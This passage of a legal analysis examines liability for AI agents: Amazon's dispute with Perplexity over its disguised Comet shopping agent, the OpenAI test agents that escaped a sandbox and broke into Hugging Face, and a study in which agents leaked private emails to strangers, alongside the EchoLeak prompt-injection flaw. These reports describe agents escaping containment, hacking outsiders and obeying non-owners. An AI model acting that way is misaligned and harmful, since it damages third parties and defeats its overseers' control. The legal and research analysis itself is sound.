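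The last kind of agent is already common; ChatGPT's agent, for instance, works on its own virtual computer. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) therefore argues that the software's location is a poor test of authorisation. If the teacher gave the same instruction to an agent in a data centre, Amazon would receive the same order from the same account, but under that test the provider might count as a hacker.

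Wu would instead ask whether the agent was acting for its user or its provider. A provider would normally share its user's right to enter, but would lose it by using the visit for its own purposes. An agent that bought the cartridge would be covered, but not one that also copied the prices of 5,000 other products for its provider's market research. The legal scholar Orin Kerr proposes a similar test in *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026). He compares a shared password to a house key that a business owner gives an employee to feed the pets. Under his test, the employee may go in to feed them but not to read the owner's letters.

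Unlike the panel's test, this one treats identical purchases alike. It also resembles the distinction between permission and authority that courts already draw for human agents. But Amazon cannot see what the teacher typed, so it could not tell at the time whether a visit was lawful. Wu replies that Amazon can examine the requests reaching its servers and obtain the rest during litigation, but litigation is an expensive way to get that information. The test would also take away most of the control that *Power Ventures* gave to website owners, and only the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court could openly abandon that decision.

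### The refused rehearing and the amended complaint

In August, Amazon asked for a rehearing. It argued that the panel should have deferred to Judge Chesney's findings of fact and followed the Ninth Circuit's 2016 decision against Power, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). It added that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by AI agents. The deference argument is fairly weak, because the panel mainly disagreed with Judge Chesney about the meaning of "access", and appeals judges decide questions of law for themselves. The precedent argument is stronger, because Power's users had also consented, and the judges held Power liable without asking whose computer sent each message. The court refused a rehearing on 10 September.

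On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint accuses Perplexity of falsely telling the Ninth Circuit that its servers did not contact Amazon's. If Amazon can prove that they did, the panel's main reason for ruling against Amazon will no longer hold. Constantin describes Amazon's new approach as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The case is now back before Judge Chesney.

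Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, the previous evening. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse cannot see customers' passwords.

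### What a website owner can still do

The panel said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that those terms require AI agents to identify themselves. A customer who shops with a disguised agent is therefore probably in breach, and Amazon can close her account or sue her. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone who used the Assistant, perhaps because they are its customers.

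American courts generally enforce online terms against a customer who had reasonable notice of them and showed that she agreed. If Amazon added its rule on agents after the teacher opened her account, it may also have to show that she had notice of the change. Quoine lost on a similar point in Singapore when it tried to rely on a risk statement it had only posted on its website.

Amazon would find it harder to enforce its terms against Perplexity, because it would need to show that Perplexity itself had accepted them, for example by opening accounts to test Comet. LinkedIn won a claim of this kind against hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn members' public profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data was probably not hacking. But the district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent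 injunction, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

Amazon could also claim that Perplexity deliberately induced customers to break their contracts. The letter of 31 October would help prove that Perplexity knew about the terms, but Amazon would still have to prove a loss, and every purchase through Comet is also a sale for Amazon. The most obvious loss is advertising income. Amazon would face a similar obstacle if it claimed trespass to its servers. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass unless they damage the computer system or impair how it works. A few thousand shoppers' browsers are unlikely to do either to Amazon's servers.

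Amazon's objections are also awkward because, as Wu notes, its own "Buy for Me" feature uses an agent to buy from other retailers' websites. Amazon presumably would not want those retailers to be able to make the agent's access count as hacking just by sending a letter.

### What the user answers for

Masnick warns that website owners can learn from the ruling whom to sue next. If the user is the one who enters the site, an owner can send her a threatening letter, which may frighten her into stopping even without a lawsuit. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against Perplexity's users. The risk seems small for someone shopping in her own account, because she has a valid password and, after *Van Buren*, breaking a rule about which software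 to use probably does not make her access unauthorised.

No court has decided whether a user is liable when her agent goes beyond her instructions, so any answer is an inference from the panel's reasoning and ordinary American law. The answer probably differs between claims.

Suppose the Assistant finds that the teacher's husband has a discount on his Amazon account, and uses his saved password to buy the cartridge there. On the panel's reasoning, the teacher accessed his account. But the Act requires intentional access, and she meant to use only her own account, so she should have a good defence. One cartridge also will not cause a $5,000 loss. Her position would be worse if she had told the Assistant to try any login it could find, or had watched it open her husband's account and let it continue.

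A claim for breach of Amazon's terms does not normally depend on what she intended. She let the Assistant use her account, so a court would probably treat its conduct there as hers, even if she did not know that Comet was disguised as Chrome. Amazon would lose almost nothing over one cartridge, so she would have more reason to fear losing her account than a lawsuit. A reseller whose agent opened 300 accounts to get around a limit of two games consoles per customer could face a serious claim, even if he had not told it to do so.

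The ruling on access does not decide who must pay for an unwanted purchase. If the Assistant buys six cartridges for $210, the teacher's liability depends on the rules about electronic contracts and apparent authority that applied to the hotel's linen. Comet's disguise probably weakens her case, because Amazon saw an ordinary order from Chrome and had no reason to think that software had placed it. If Comet had identified itself, she could have argued that Amazon should have queried an odd order. Amazon could hardly claim to have trusted the Assistant's judgment, since it called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. In practice, she would return the five extra cartridges.

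The agent might also say something false. If she asks it to complain about a late parcel and it reports that the parcel never arrived, Amazon may refund $85 that she is not owed. She has not committed fraud, because she did not know the report was false, but Amazon can probably recover the money as a mistaken payment. If she finds out and keeps the refund, she also risks a fraud claim.

She could try to recover her losses from Perplexity. The panel expressly did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, for example for negligence, for the Assistant's actions. Its finding that she accessed Amazon also does not mean that she chose every click. In a claim between her and Perplexity, it would matter a great deal that Perplexity's servers sent the command for the click that bought six cartridges.

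She would need records to prove it. HaystackID points out that she may have only the conversation, while Perplexity holds the instructions its servers sent. If Amazon sues her alone, she may need a subpoena to get those instructions. Perplexity can keep deleting old records in the meantime, because a letter asking a company that isn't part of the lawsuit to preserve records does not by itself oblige it to do so.

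## OpenAI's agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked the agents to go there, whereas Comet's users had asked it to go to Amazon. A company harmed in this way often has no contract with the developer, so it must rely on tort law or an anti-hacking statute. Two lawsuits over the intrusion are before the California courts, but neither appears to seek compensation for Hugging Face.

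### How the intrusion happened

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have no open route to the internet. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting cyberattacks, because it wanted to see their full abilities. The agents got out of the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

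In its later technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The log of their actions contained more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

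Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the attack. Its staff shut the agents out, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials, brought in outside investigators and told the police. On 16 July it announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July and informed Hugging Face the next day. *California sues OpenAI over the rogue AI agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead reports that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Either way, Hugging Face had stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

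Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That would not prevent a negligence claim, which requires only carelessness. Hugging Face might also have a contract claim, because OpenAI publishes some models on its platform and presumably accepted its terms of use. Most companies that an escaped agent might reach would have no such terms to rely on.

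### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows courts to stop business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A claimant shows that a practice is unlawful by identifying another law that it breaks. LASST cites the state's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*.

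A private claimant can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where a doctors' association had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. But an organisation cannot count what it spends on preparing the lawsuit, so LASST will need to show what other work the hack forced it to do.

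Proving that OpenAI broke the anti-hacking law may be harder. OpenAI ran the agents itself, so it cannot argue, as Perplexity did, that a user gained the access. But the law applies to people who act "knowingly", and OpenAI apparently did not know its agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the break-in. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST alleges either actual knowledge or "willful blindness" by OpenAI's employees or officers. In American law, wilful blindness generally means believing that something is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation. Emails in which managers discussed earlier escapes and chose not to investigate would be strong evidence of it, but a careless failure to connect two security alerts would not be enough.

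LASST also argues that OpenAI acts unfairly by making other organisations bear the consequences of its risky decisions. This argument may be the safer one because it doesn't require proving a breach of the anti-hacking law.

The group wants an injunction but no damages. The injunction would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and from using unfair business practices. The ban on knowing access might change very little, because OpenAI would say it has never knowingly done this. An order requiring specific controls on hacking tests would be easier to enforce. An OpenAI spokesperson called the suit "completely without merit".

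### California's public nuisance claim

A coalition of 15 states had already demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in the same court as LASST. He alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safety practices.

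The complaint covers much more than the Hugging Face intrusion. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint describes incidents at RubyGems, a library of software packages, and at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In another case, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that Bonta called the July attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

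In California, a public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples include a polluted river and a blocked road. Courts have sometimes extended the doctrine further, as in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Oklahoma's Supreme Court declined to extend it in 2021, when it rejected a public nuisance claim over the marketing of opioids.

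OpenAI will probably argue that a break-in at one company harms that company and not the public. Bonta seems to be answering with the risk of something worse, since Barmann reports that the complaint raises the possibility of agents interfering with power grids and hospitals. The strength of that answer may depend on how many of the 80 incidents reached outside organisations. If most stayed inside OpenAI's network, they suggest a serious internal problem at OpenAI, but if dozens reached other organisations, the claim looks much more like a traditional nuisance.

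Bonta wants an order to end the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits made through wrongdoing. None of these remedies is designed to compensate Hugging Face, although Barmann describes the suit as seeking "monetary damages". The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000, but the total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties by counting a very large number of misleading marketing communications.

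OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

Neither California suit had produced a reported ruling by early December 2026, and the reported claims do not include ordinary negligence. Florida's attorney general did plead negligence, along with strict liability, in a June 2026 suit over ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). Negligence would add little to the California suits, because neither LASST nor the state seeks compensation for damage to its computers, but it is an obvious claim to consider for a company that agents have broken into.

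### The duty to outsiders

A developer that tests its own agents on its own computers is the obvious defendant if they hack another company. Stan (2026) writes in *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent hacks a company without being told to, but that overstates the uncertainty in a case like this one. The difficult questions are what the victim must prove and which of its losses count.

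A hypothetical company in Sacramento stores building plans for 300 architects. An AI developer's agents escape from a test, break into the company's servers and alter its software. The company has no contract with the developer, so it sues for negligence and must first show that the developer owed it a duty of care.

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019) explains that courts presume a duty when carelessness injures a person or damages property. They then consider whether an exception is justified, based on factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct, and what burden a duty would impose. None of these factors seems to help a developer whose agents damaged another company's property.

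But the presumption does not extend to pure economic loss. In October 2015, an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles began leaking, and the leak lasted four months. About 15,000 people moved out of the area, and local businesses, including a day care and a martial arts school, lost many of their customers. The businesses sued the gas company for lost income but did not claim any injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that the gas company owed them no duty to prevent such losses.

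Cuéllar, who wrote the court's opinion, was mainly worried about where liability would end. If a restaurant near the leak could claim, perhaps its suppliers could too, and so could the businesses where the suppliers' staff spend their wages. The main exception is for a "special relationship", in which the defendant carried out a transaction meant to benefit the claimant. For example, a builder hired by a landlord was liable to the landlord's tenant, a restaurant that could not use its premises because he worked too slowly. The court recognised that its rule could be harsh, and Public Justice notes that the court invited the legislature to improve it.

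An architect who loses a commission because she cannot open her plans is in much the same position as the martial arts school. The developer's test was not meant to benefit her, so she probably cannot recover her lost income from the developer in negligence. She may have a contract claim against the storage company, subject to any liability cap in its terms.

The storage company is better placed, but only if a court accepts that the agents damaged its property. Its servers are physically intact, and in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that lost data was not a physical loss under an insurance policy. That court was interpreting the policy's wording, so its ruling does not settle what counts as property damage in negligence. The company could answer that a server is damaged in practice if nobody can safely use it until it has been wiped.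 It could also cite *Intel v. Hamidi*, where the court treated impairing a computer's operation as harm to property. The company's argument would be much weaker if the agents only read files and left.

The anti-hacking law lets the owner of a computer or of data claim compensation, expressly including the reasonable cost of checking whether anything was altered. Under this law, the company would not have to argue about property damage, but it would have to prove that the developer acted knowingly.

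| Loss | Amount | Negligence | Anti-hacking law, if the developer acted knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping and rebuilding servers | $180,000 | Yes, if the alterations count as property damage | Yes |
| Checking what the agents altered | $120,000 | Probably, on the same condition | Yes |
| Company's lost profits while offline | $250,000 | Probably, on the same condition | Probably |
| An architect's lost commission | $90,000 | Probably not | Possibly, if the agents took or altered her plans |

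### Warnings before July

The company must next show that the developer was careless. The best evidence of this in the real intrusion is OpenAI's technical report, which describes two months of warnings.

On 8 May an agent could not finish a spreadsheet task without internet access, so it tried to get around the restriction and failed. By 26 May other agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of these cases. The same day, agents used login tokens that other people had left exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July break-in.

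On 27 June a security tool detected agents probing OpenAI's network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service, so they took the service offline and tightened the controls. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

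OpenAI can reasonably reply that the agents escaped in July through a flaw nobody had known about, and that it had just fixed the earlier one. It calls the attack on Hugging Face unprecedented and reports that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise in early July how significant the agents' communication with one another was.

But a claimant in California does not need to show that the defendant could have predicted the exact flaw or victim. Cuéllar notes that courts look at the general sort of conduct involved. A company usually cannot excuse itself because one team did not tell another what it knew, as State Farm found. After 5 July, another escape seems clearly foreseeable. It is slightly less clear that a reasonable developer would have expected serious harm to an outsider, but OpenAI had told these agents to hack, and their safeguards were off.

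Another company's model had also shown warning signs. KQED reports that in April a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. The model did so, then went further than asked and found a way to the wider internet.

OpenAI concedes in its report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". This statement is of limited use in proving negligence, because a court must judge the company without hindsight. The dates of the alerts and what staff decided after each one are better evidence. In California, as in the federal courts, a claimant generally cannot use OpenAI's later safety improvements to prove negligence.

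Of the 80 losses of control, only those that happened before the break-in can show that it was foreseeable. Constantin reports that the attack on RubyGems happened in May, so that attack could help a claimant if OpenAI knew or should have known about it by July. Incidents from August or September could instead support an injunction or a claim by the victim of a later intrusion.

### What a careful developer would have spent

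A company that foresees a risk does not have to prevent it at any cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm multiplied by its probability. California juries hear a more general instruction about reasonable care, but the formula helps organise the argument.

Assume that a harmful escape would cost outsiders $6 million on average. All the figures here are invented.

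| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a harmful escape, without and with it | Expected harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have someone watch the network overnight, before any warning | $50,000 | 2% and 1% | $60,000 |
| Pause testing for two weeks, before any warning | $400,000 | 2% and 0.5% | $90,000 |
| Pause testing for two weeks, after agents have escaped | $400,000 | 30% and 5% | $1,500,000 |

On these numbers, a careful developer would pay for overnight monitoring from the start but would not pause its tests without a reason. Once agents have escaped, a pause is worth nearly four times its cost, so the alerts of May and June matter a great deal to a claim against OpenAI.

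The weak point in this calculation is the $6 million figure for average harm. If one escape in 40 caused $1 billion of damage, say by disrupting a hospital network, the average would be about $31 million. A pause would then be worth its cost even before any warning, because it would prevent about $463,000 of expected harm. Nobody has reliable figures for events this rare, so each side's expert could choose a plausible number that supports that side. The developer could also argue that the cost of a pause includes the harm from delaying tests that make its models safer.

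A court would also consider what other developers do. OpenAI's comment that every major lab has the same problem may help it a little, since it suggests the problem is difficult. But a court can find a whole industry careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs did not carry radios.

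Complying with California's frontier AI law would not prove that a developer was careful, either. The law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED reports that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI therefore had no duty under that law to report the intrusion, but whether it should have stopped the tests in June is a separate question.

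### Causation and shared blame

A precaution helps the claimant only if it would have prevented the loss. OpenAI fixed the flaw that agents had exploited in June, but this did not protect Hugging Face because the agents found another. Pausing the tests would almost certainly have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI reports that the system-level safeguards in its products would have identified the activity as unsafe. A claimant could argue that OpenAI should have kept that monitoring running and switched off only the features that stopped the models from hacking.

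OpenAI's slowness to notice the attack probably caused less damage. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by the time OpenAI became suspicious on 19 July. An earlier call might have saved Hugging Face part of the cost of investigating an unknown attacker, but only a call before 11 July could have prevented the break-in.

The developer would also argue that the victim was partly at fault. The agents got into Hugging Face through flaws in its software, using credentials its users had exposed. California reduces damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault but does not bar the claim, however large that share is. If the Sacramento company proved losses of $550,000 and a jury found it 20% responsible for ignoring a known flaw, it would recover $440,000. The developer would normally have to pay all of that even if a software supplier was also partly at fault, but could then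 seek a contribution from the supplier.

### The defence that the AI acted alone

In California, a developer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided to break in. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", so the rule also covers vendors and deployers. Assemblymember Maggy Krell's bill AB 316 added the section, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

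The legislature acted even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with this defence. It cited Air Canada's chatbot case as a failed attempt, but that example is doubtful because the airline did not put its argument that way.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as banning any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

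The developer in the Sacramento case cannot argue that the agents acted on their own and it is therefore not liable, but it can argue that no careful developer would have expected agents to do this. The distinction may be hard to apply, because both arguments may rely on the same expert's testimony that the behaviour was new and surprising. The second argument is about what the developer should have known, so the company can answer it with evidence of earlier escapes.

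The section also still requires claimants to prove every element of their case, as the committee noted. LASST cites the section in its complaint, but the section does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. It may have the most effect in settlement talks and at the start of a case, because it removes an argument that could have delayed the claim.

### Whether developers should pay without fault

If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its agents escaped anyway, a negligence claim fails and the victim bears the loss. Strict liability would make the developer pay without proof of carelessness. Product liability is one form of strict liability, but it would probably not have helped Hugging Face. California law and the EU's Product Liability Directive both generally require that a product was put on the market, and OpenAI never did that with the research prototype that did most of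 the damage.

American courts also impose strict liability on people who keep wild animals or carry out unusually dangerous activities. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), an exterminator released cyanide gas in a basement, and it seeped into the shop next door and poisoned an employee. The California Supreme Court held him liable regardless of how careful he had been. To decide whether an activity is unusually dangerous, courts consider how serious the danger is, whether reasonable care could remove it, and whether the activity is common.

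There is a good argument that testing an agent's hacking ability with its safeguards off belongs in this category. Few companies run such tests, which put outsiders at risk without their consent. Those outsiders also have little chance of finding out what went wrong. When Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, the company sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents, according to his complaint as Stanciuc reports it. A small company harmed by a test would probably have even more trouble proving carelessness. Strict liability would also make a developer consider how many dangerous tests to run, whereas in a negligence case the court usually examines only how carefully the developer ran the test that went wrong.

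The main objection to strict liability for accidents in these tests is that the tests help make AI safer. OpenAI runs them to find out what its models can do and what safeguards they need. If a developer were strictly liable for accidents in testing but only liable for negligence after release, it would have a reason to test less and release sooner. This is a strong objection to a rule limited to testing, but it would be weaker if the same rule applied to a released agent that broke into other companies' systems.

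Another objection is that developers could remove the danger with reasonable care, for example by running the tests on computers with no physical connection to any network. If so, a court may decline to treat testing as unusually dangerous. But this argument is awkward for OpenAI, because it implies that a careful developer could have prevented the attack. If a disconnected computer cannot run a realistic test, the danger is harder to remove and the case for strict liability is stronger.

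Strict liability would also leave the architects without a remedy, because it generally covers physical harm and their loss would be purely economic. The businesses near the gas leak had pleaded strict liability for an ultrahazardous activity too, according to Midpage's *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty*.

A court could help claimants while still applying negligence law. Under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), a Californian court can presume carelessness if the accident is of a kind that does not normally happen without it and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. The defendant must then produce evidence that it was careful. OpenAI controlled the test environment, but it would argue that an unknown flaw in another company's software can defeat even a careful developer's precautions. For most agents, this approach seems better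 than strict liability because it addresses the lack of evidence and still protects a developer that can show it took care. The case for strict liability is stronger for hacking tests run with the safeguards off.

### The position in England

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement on AI harms four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) finds the Taskforce's position largely unchanged from the earlier draft. The statement covers only unintended harm. Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce (Fountain Court, 2026).

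The Taskforce concluded that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. This would protect a developer whose customer used its model in a way the developer could not have foreseen. It would give little protection to a developer in OpenAI's position, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and had seen them escape before.

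English law limits claims for pure economic loss much as California law does. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen carelessly cut the power cable to a factory that was melting metal. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but not the £1,767 in profit it would have made on four more melts if the power had stayed on. A customer who merely lost access to a service because of the agents could therefore not claim its lost profits. A company whose servers the agents had damaged could claim the profits it lost because of that damage, if the court accepted that altered software was damaged property.

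England's strict liability rule from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) would not fill the gap. It applies when something dangerous escapes from the defendant's land, but it protects only the claimant's interests in land.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act, but it has not issued any rules on AI agents. Forkast reports that in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal guidance specific to agentic AI. At that time, a bill that would make the FTC the main authority for consumer agents was only a discussion draft.

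On 1 July the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI. According to Reed Smith, the FTC states expressly in the proposal that AI products are not exempt from section 5. But the proposal mainly concerns companies that secretly distort their systems' answers for ideological reasons, so it offers little guidance on a hacking test that goes wrong.

The FTC's investigation is more relevant. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of her report, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

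If the FTC brings a case, it could argue that OpenAI deceived customers about its safety practices, much as Bonta does. It could also argue that the testing was unfair. For that, it would have to show that the testing substantially harmed consumers, that they could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the benefits did not outweigh it. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC's power over unfair practices covers poor cybersecurity. But Wyndham, a hotel company, had failed to protect its own customers' data, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company.

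Hugging Face could not bring such a claim itself, because only the FTC can enforce section 5. Hugging Face might not get any money from an FTC case either. The US Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC cannot obtain refunds for victims when it goes straight to court for an injunction. The FTC can still seek refunds, mainly for consumers, after winning an administrative case, but this route is slower.

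## An experiment in which agents disclosed personal data

In early 2026, researchers at Northeastern, Harvard, MIT and other institutions found that an agent may hand over private emails to a stranger who simply asks for them, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to reach Hugging Face's private files. The emails in the experiment belonged to an invented person. If he had been real, he and the people who wrote to him would have had no contract with whoever supplied the agent. European data-protection law lets people in that position claim compensation, while American law often requires them to show that the leak has already harmed them.

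### What the agents gave away

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents using OpenClaw, a free program that connects an AI model to messaging, memory and other tools. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine. It could use email and the chat service Discord, store files and run commands without restriction. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave.

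One of the agents, Jarvis, managed the mailbox of Danny, a fictional graphic designer in Austin, Texas. The researchers planted Danny's Social Security number, bank details and medical information in everyday emails, such as a request for a refund on some shoes. During the set-up, they told Jarvis to email the Social Security number, but it declined, so they sent the message themselves.

A tester who was not the owner then wrote to Jarvis, mentioned Danny and said he had an urgent deadline. He asked for a list of the emails from the past 12 hours, and the agent gave him six. When he asked for their contents, it sent him the text, including the Social Security number and bank account number. When he told it to check for omissions, it listed all 18 conversations. Yet the agent had refused a direct request for "the SSN in the email".

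Another agent, Ash, gave the same tester a file listing 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. It then supplied the full text of nine. He had accused the agent of breaching his privacy, and it had apologised before complying.

### What a set of case studies can prove

The paper describes eleven cases in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted. These counts don't give a failure rate, because Shapira and colleagues chose the cases for what they revealed and write that they did not aim to estimate failure rates. Estimating a rate would require counting every request, including the routine ones that the agents handled properly.

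The software was also at an early stage, and the testers were trying to break it. Both detailed accounts of leaked emails involve agents running on Kimi. The law firm Akerman writes in *Pandora's Bots* that the weaknesses appeared across both models, and the Claude agents did carry out most of the tasks that strangers gave them. But the study can't be used to compare how often each model would leak a bank account number.

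A single success still matters because an attacker can keep trying. If an agent complies with 1% of such requests, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A court would find the study most useful as evidence of what a deployer should have known. A company that connected an agent to its mailbox in the summer of 2026 could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen this kind of leak, though it could fairly object that its agent had fewer permissions than Jarvis.

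An attacker may not even need to talk to the agent. In 2025 security researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed prompt injection. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could read the email, follow the instructions and send internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

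### Controller and processor

Suppose a Dublin company that rents out 300 flats uses an AI agent to run its mailbox. New tenants email their bank details and their Personal Public Service (PPS) numbers, which identify them to the Irish state. One tenant has attached a doctor's letter explaining why her rent was late. On Thursday night, a man who says he works for the company's plumber asks the agent for the day's messages, and the agent sends him 18 emails from nine tenants.

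Shapira and colleagues ask, but do not answer, who is at fault when an agent obeys the wrong person: the person who made the request, the agent's owner, the makers of the software or the provider of the model. The GDPR offers a starting point. Under Article 4, the property company is the controller because it decided why and how to use its tenants' data. The agent cannot be a controller because it is not a person.

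The vendor that hosts the agent is normally a processor, because it handles the emails on the company's behalf. Article 28 requires the company to choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees and to sign a contract under which the processor acts only on the company's documented instructions. If the vendor sends the text to a model developer, the developer is usually another processor, and the company must have authorised its involvement. A vendor that also uses the tenants' emails to train its own model becomes a controller for that purpose.

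If the company had instead installed OpenClaw on its own computer, the programmers who wrote it would usually be neither controller nor processor, because they would never handle the emails. If Danny had been a real person in Dublin using Jarvis only for his private mail, the GDPR would not have applied to him, because it exempts purely personal and household activities.

### Whether the security was good enough

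Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security for personal data. Article 25 requires the controller to build in safeguards from the start and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. An agent that answers questions about repairs probably doesn't need access to doctors' letters. Under Article 32, both controller and processor must take security measures that suit the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost.

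The Court of Justice of the European Union explained how to apply these rules in case C-340/21. Hackers had obtained data about more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it online. One of those people sued, saying she feared criminals might blackmail, assault or kidnap her. According to ICLR's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a report of the judgment, the Court held that a breach does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR does not oblige controllers to prevent every breach.

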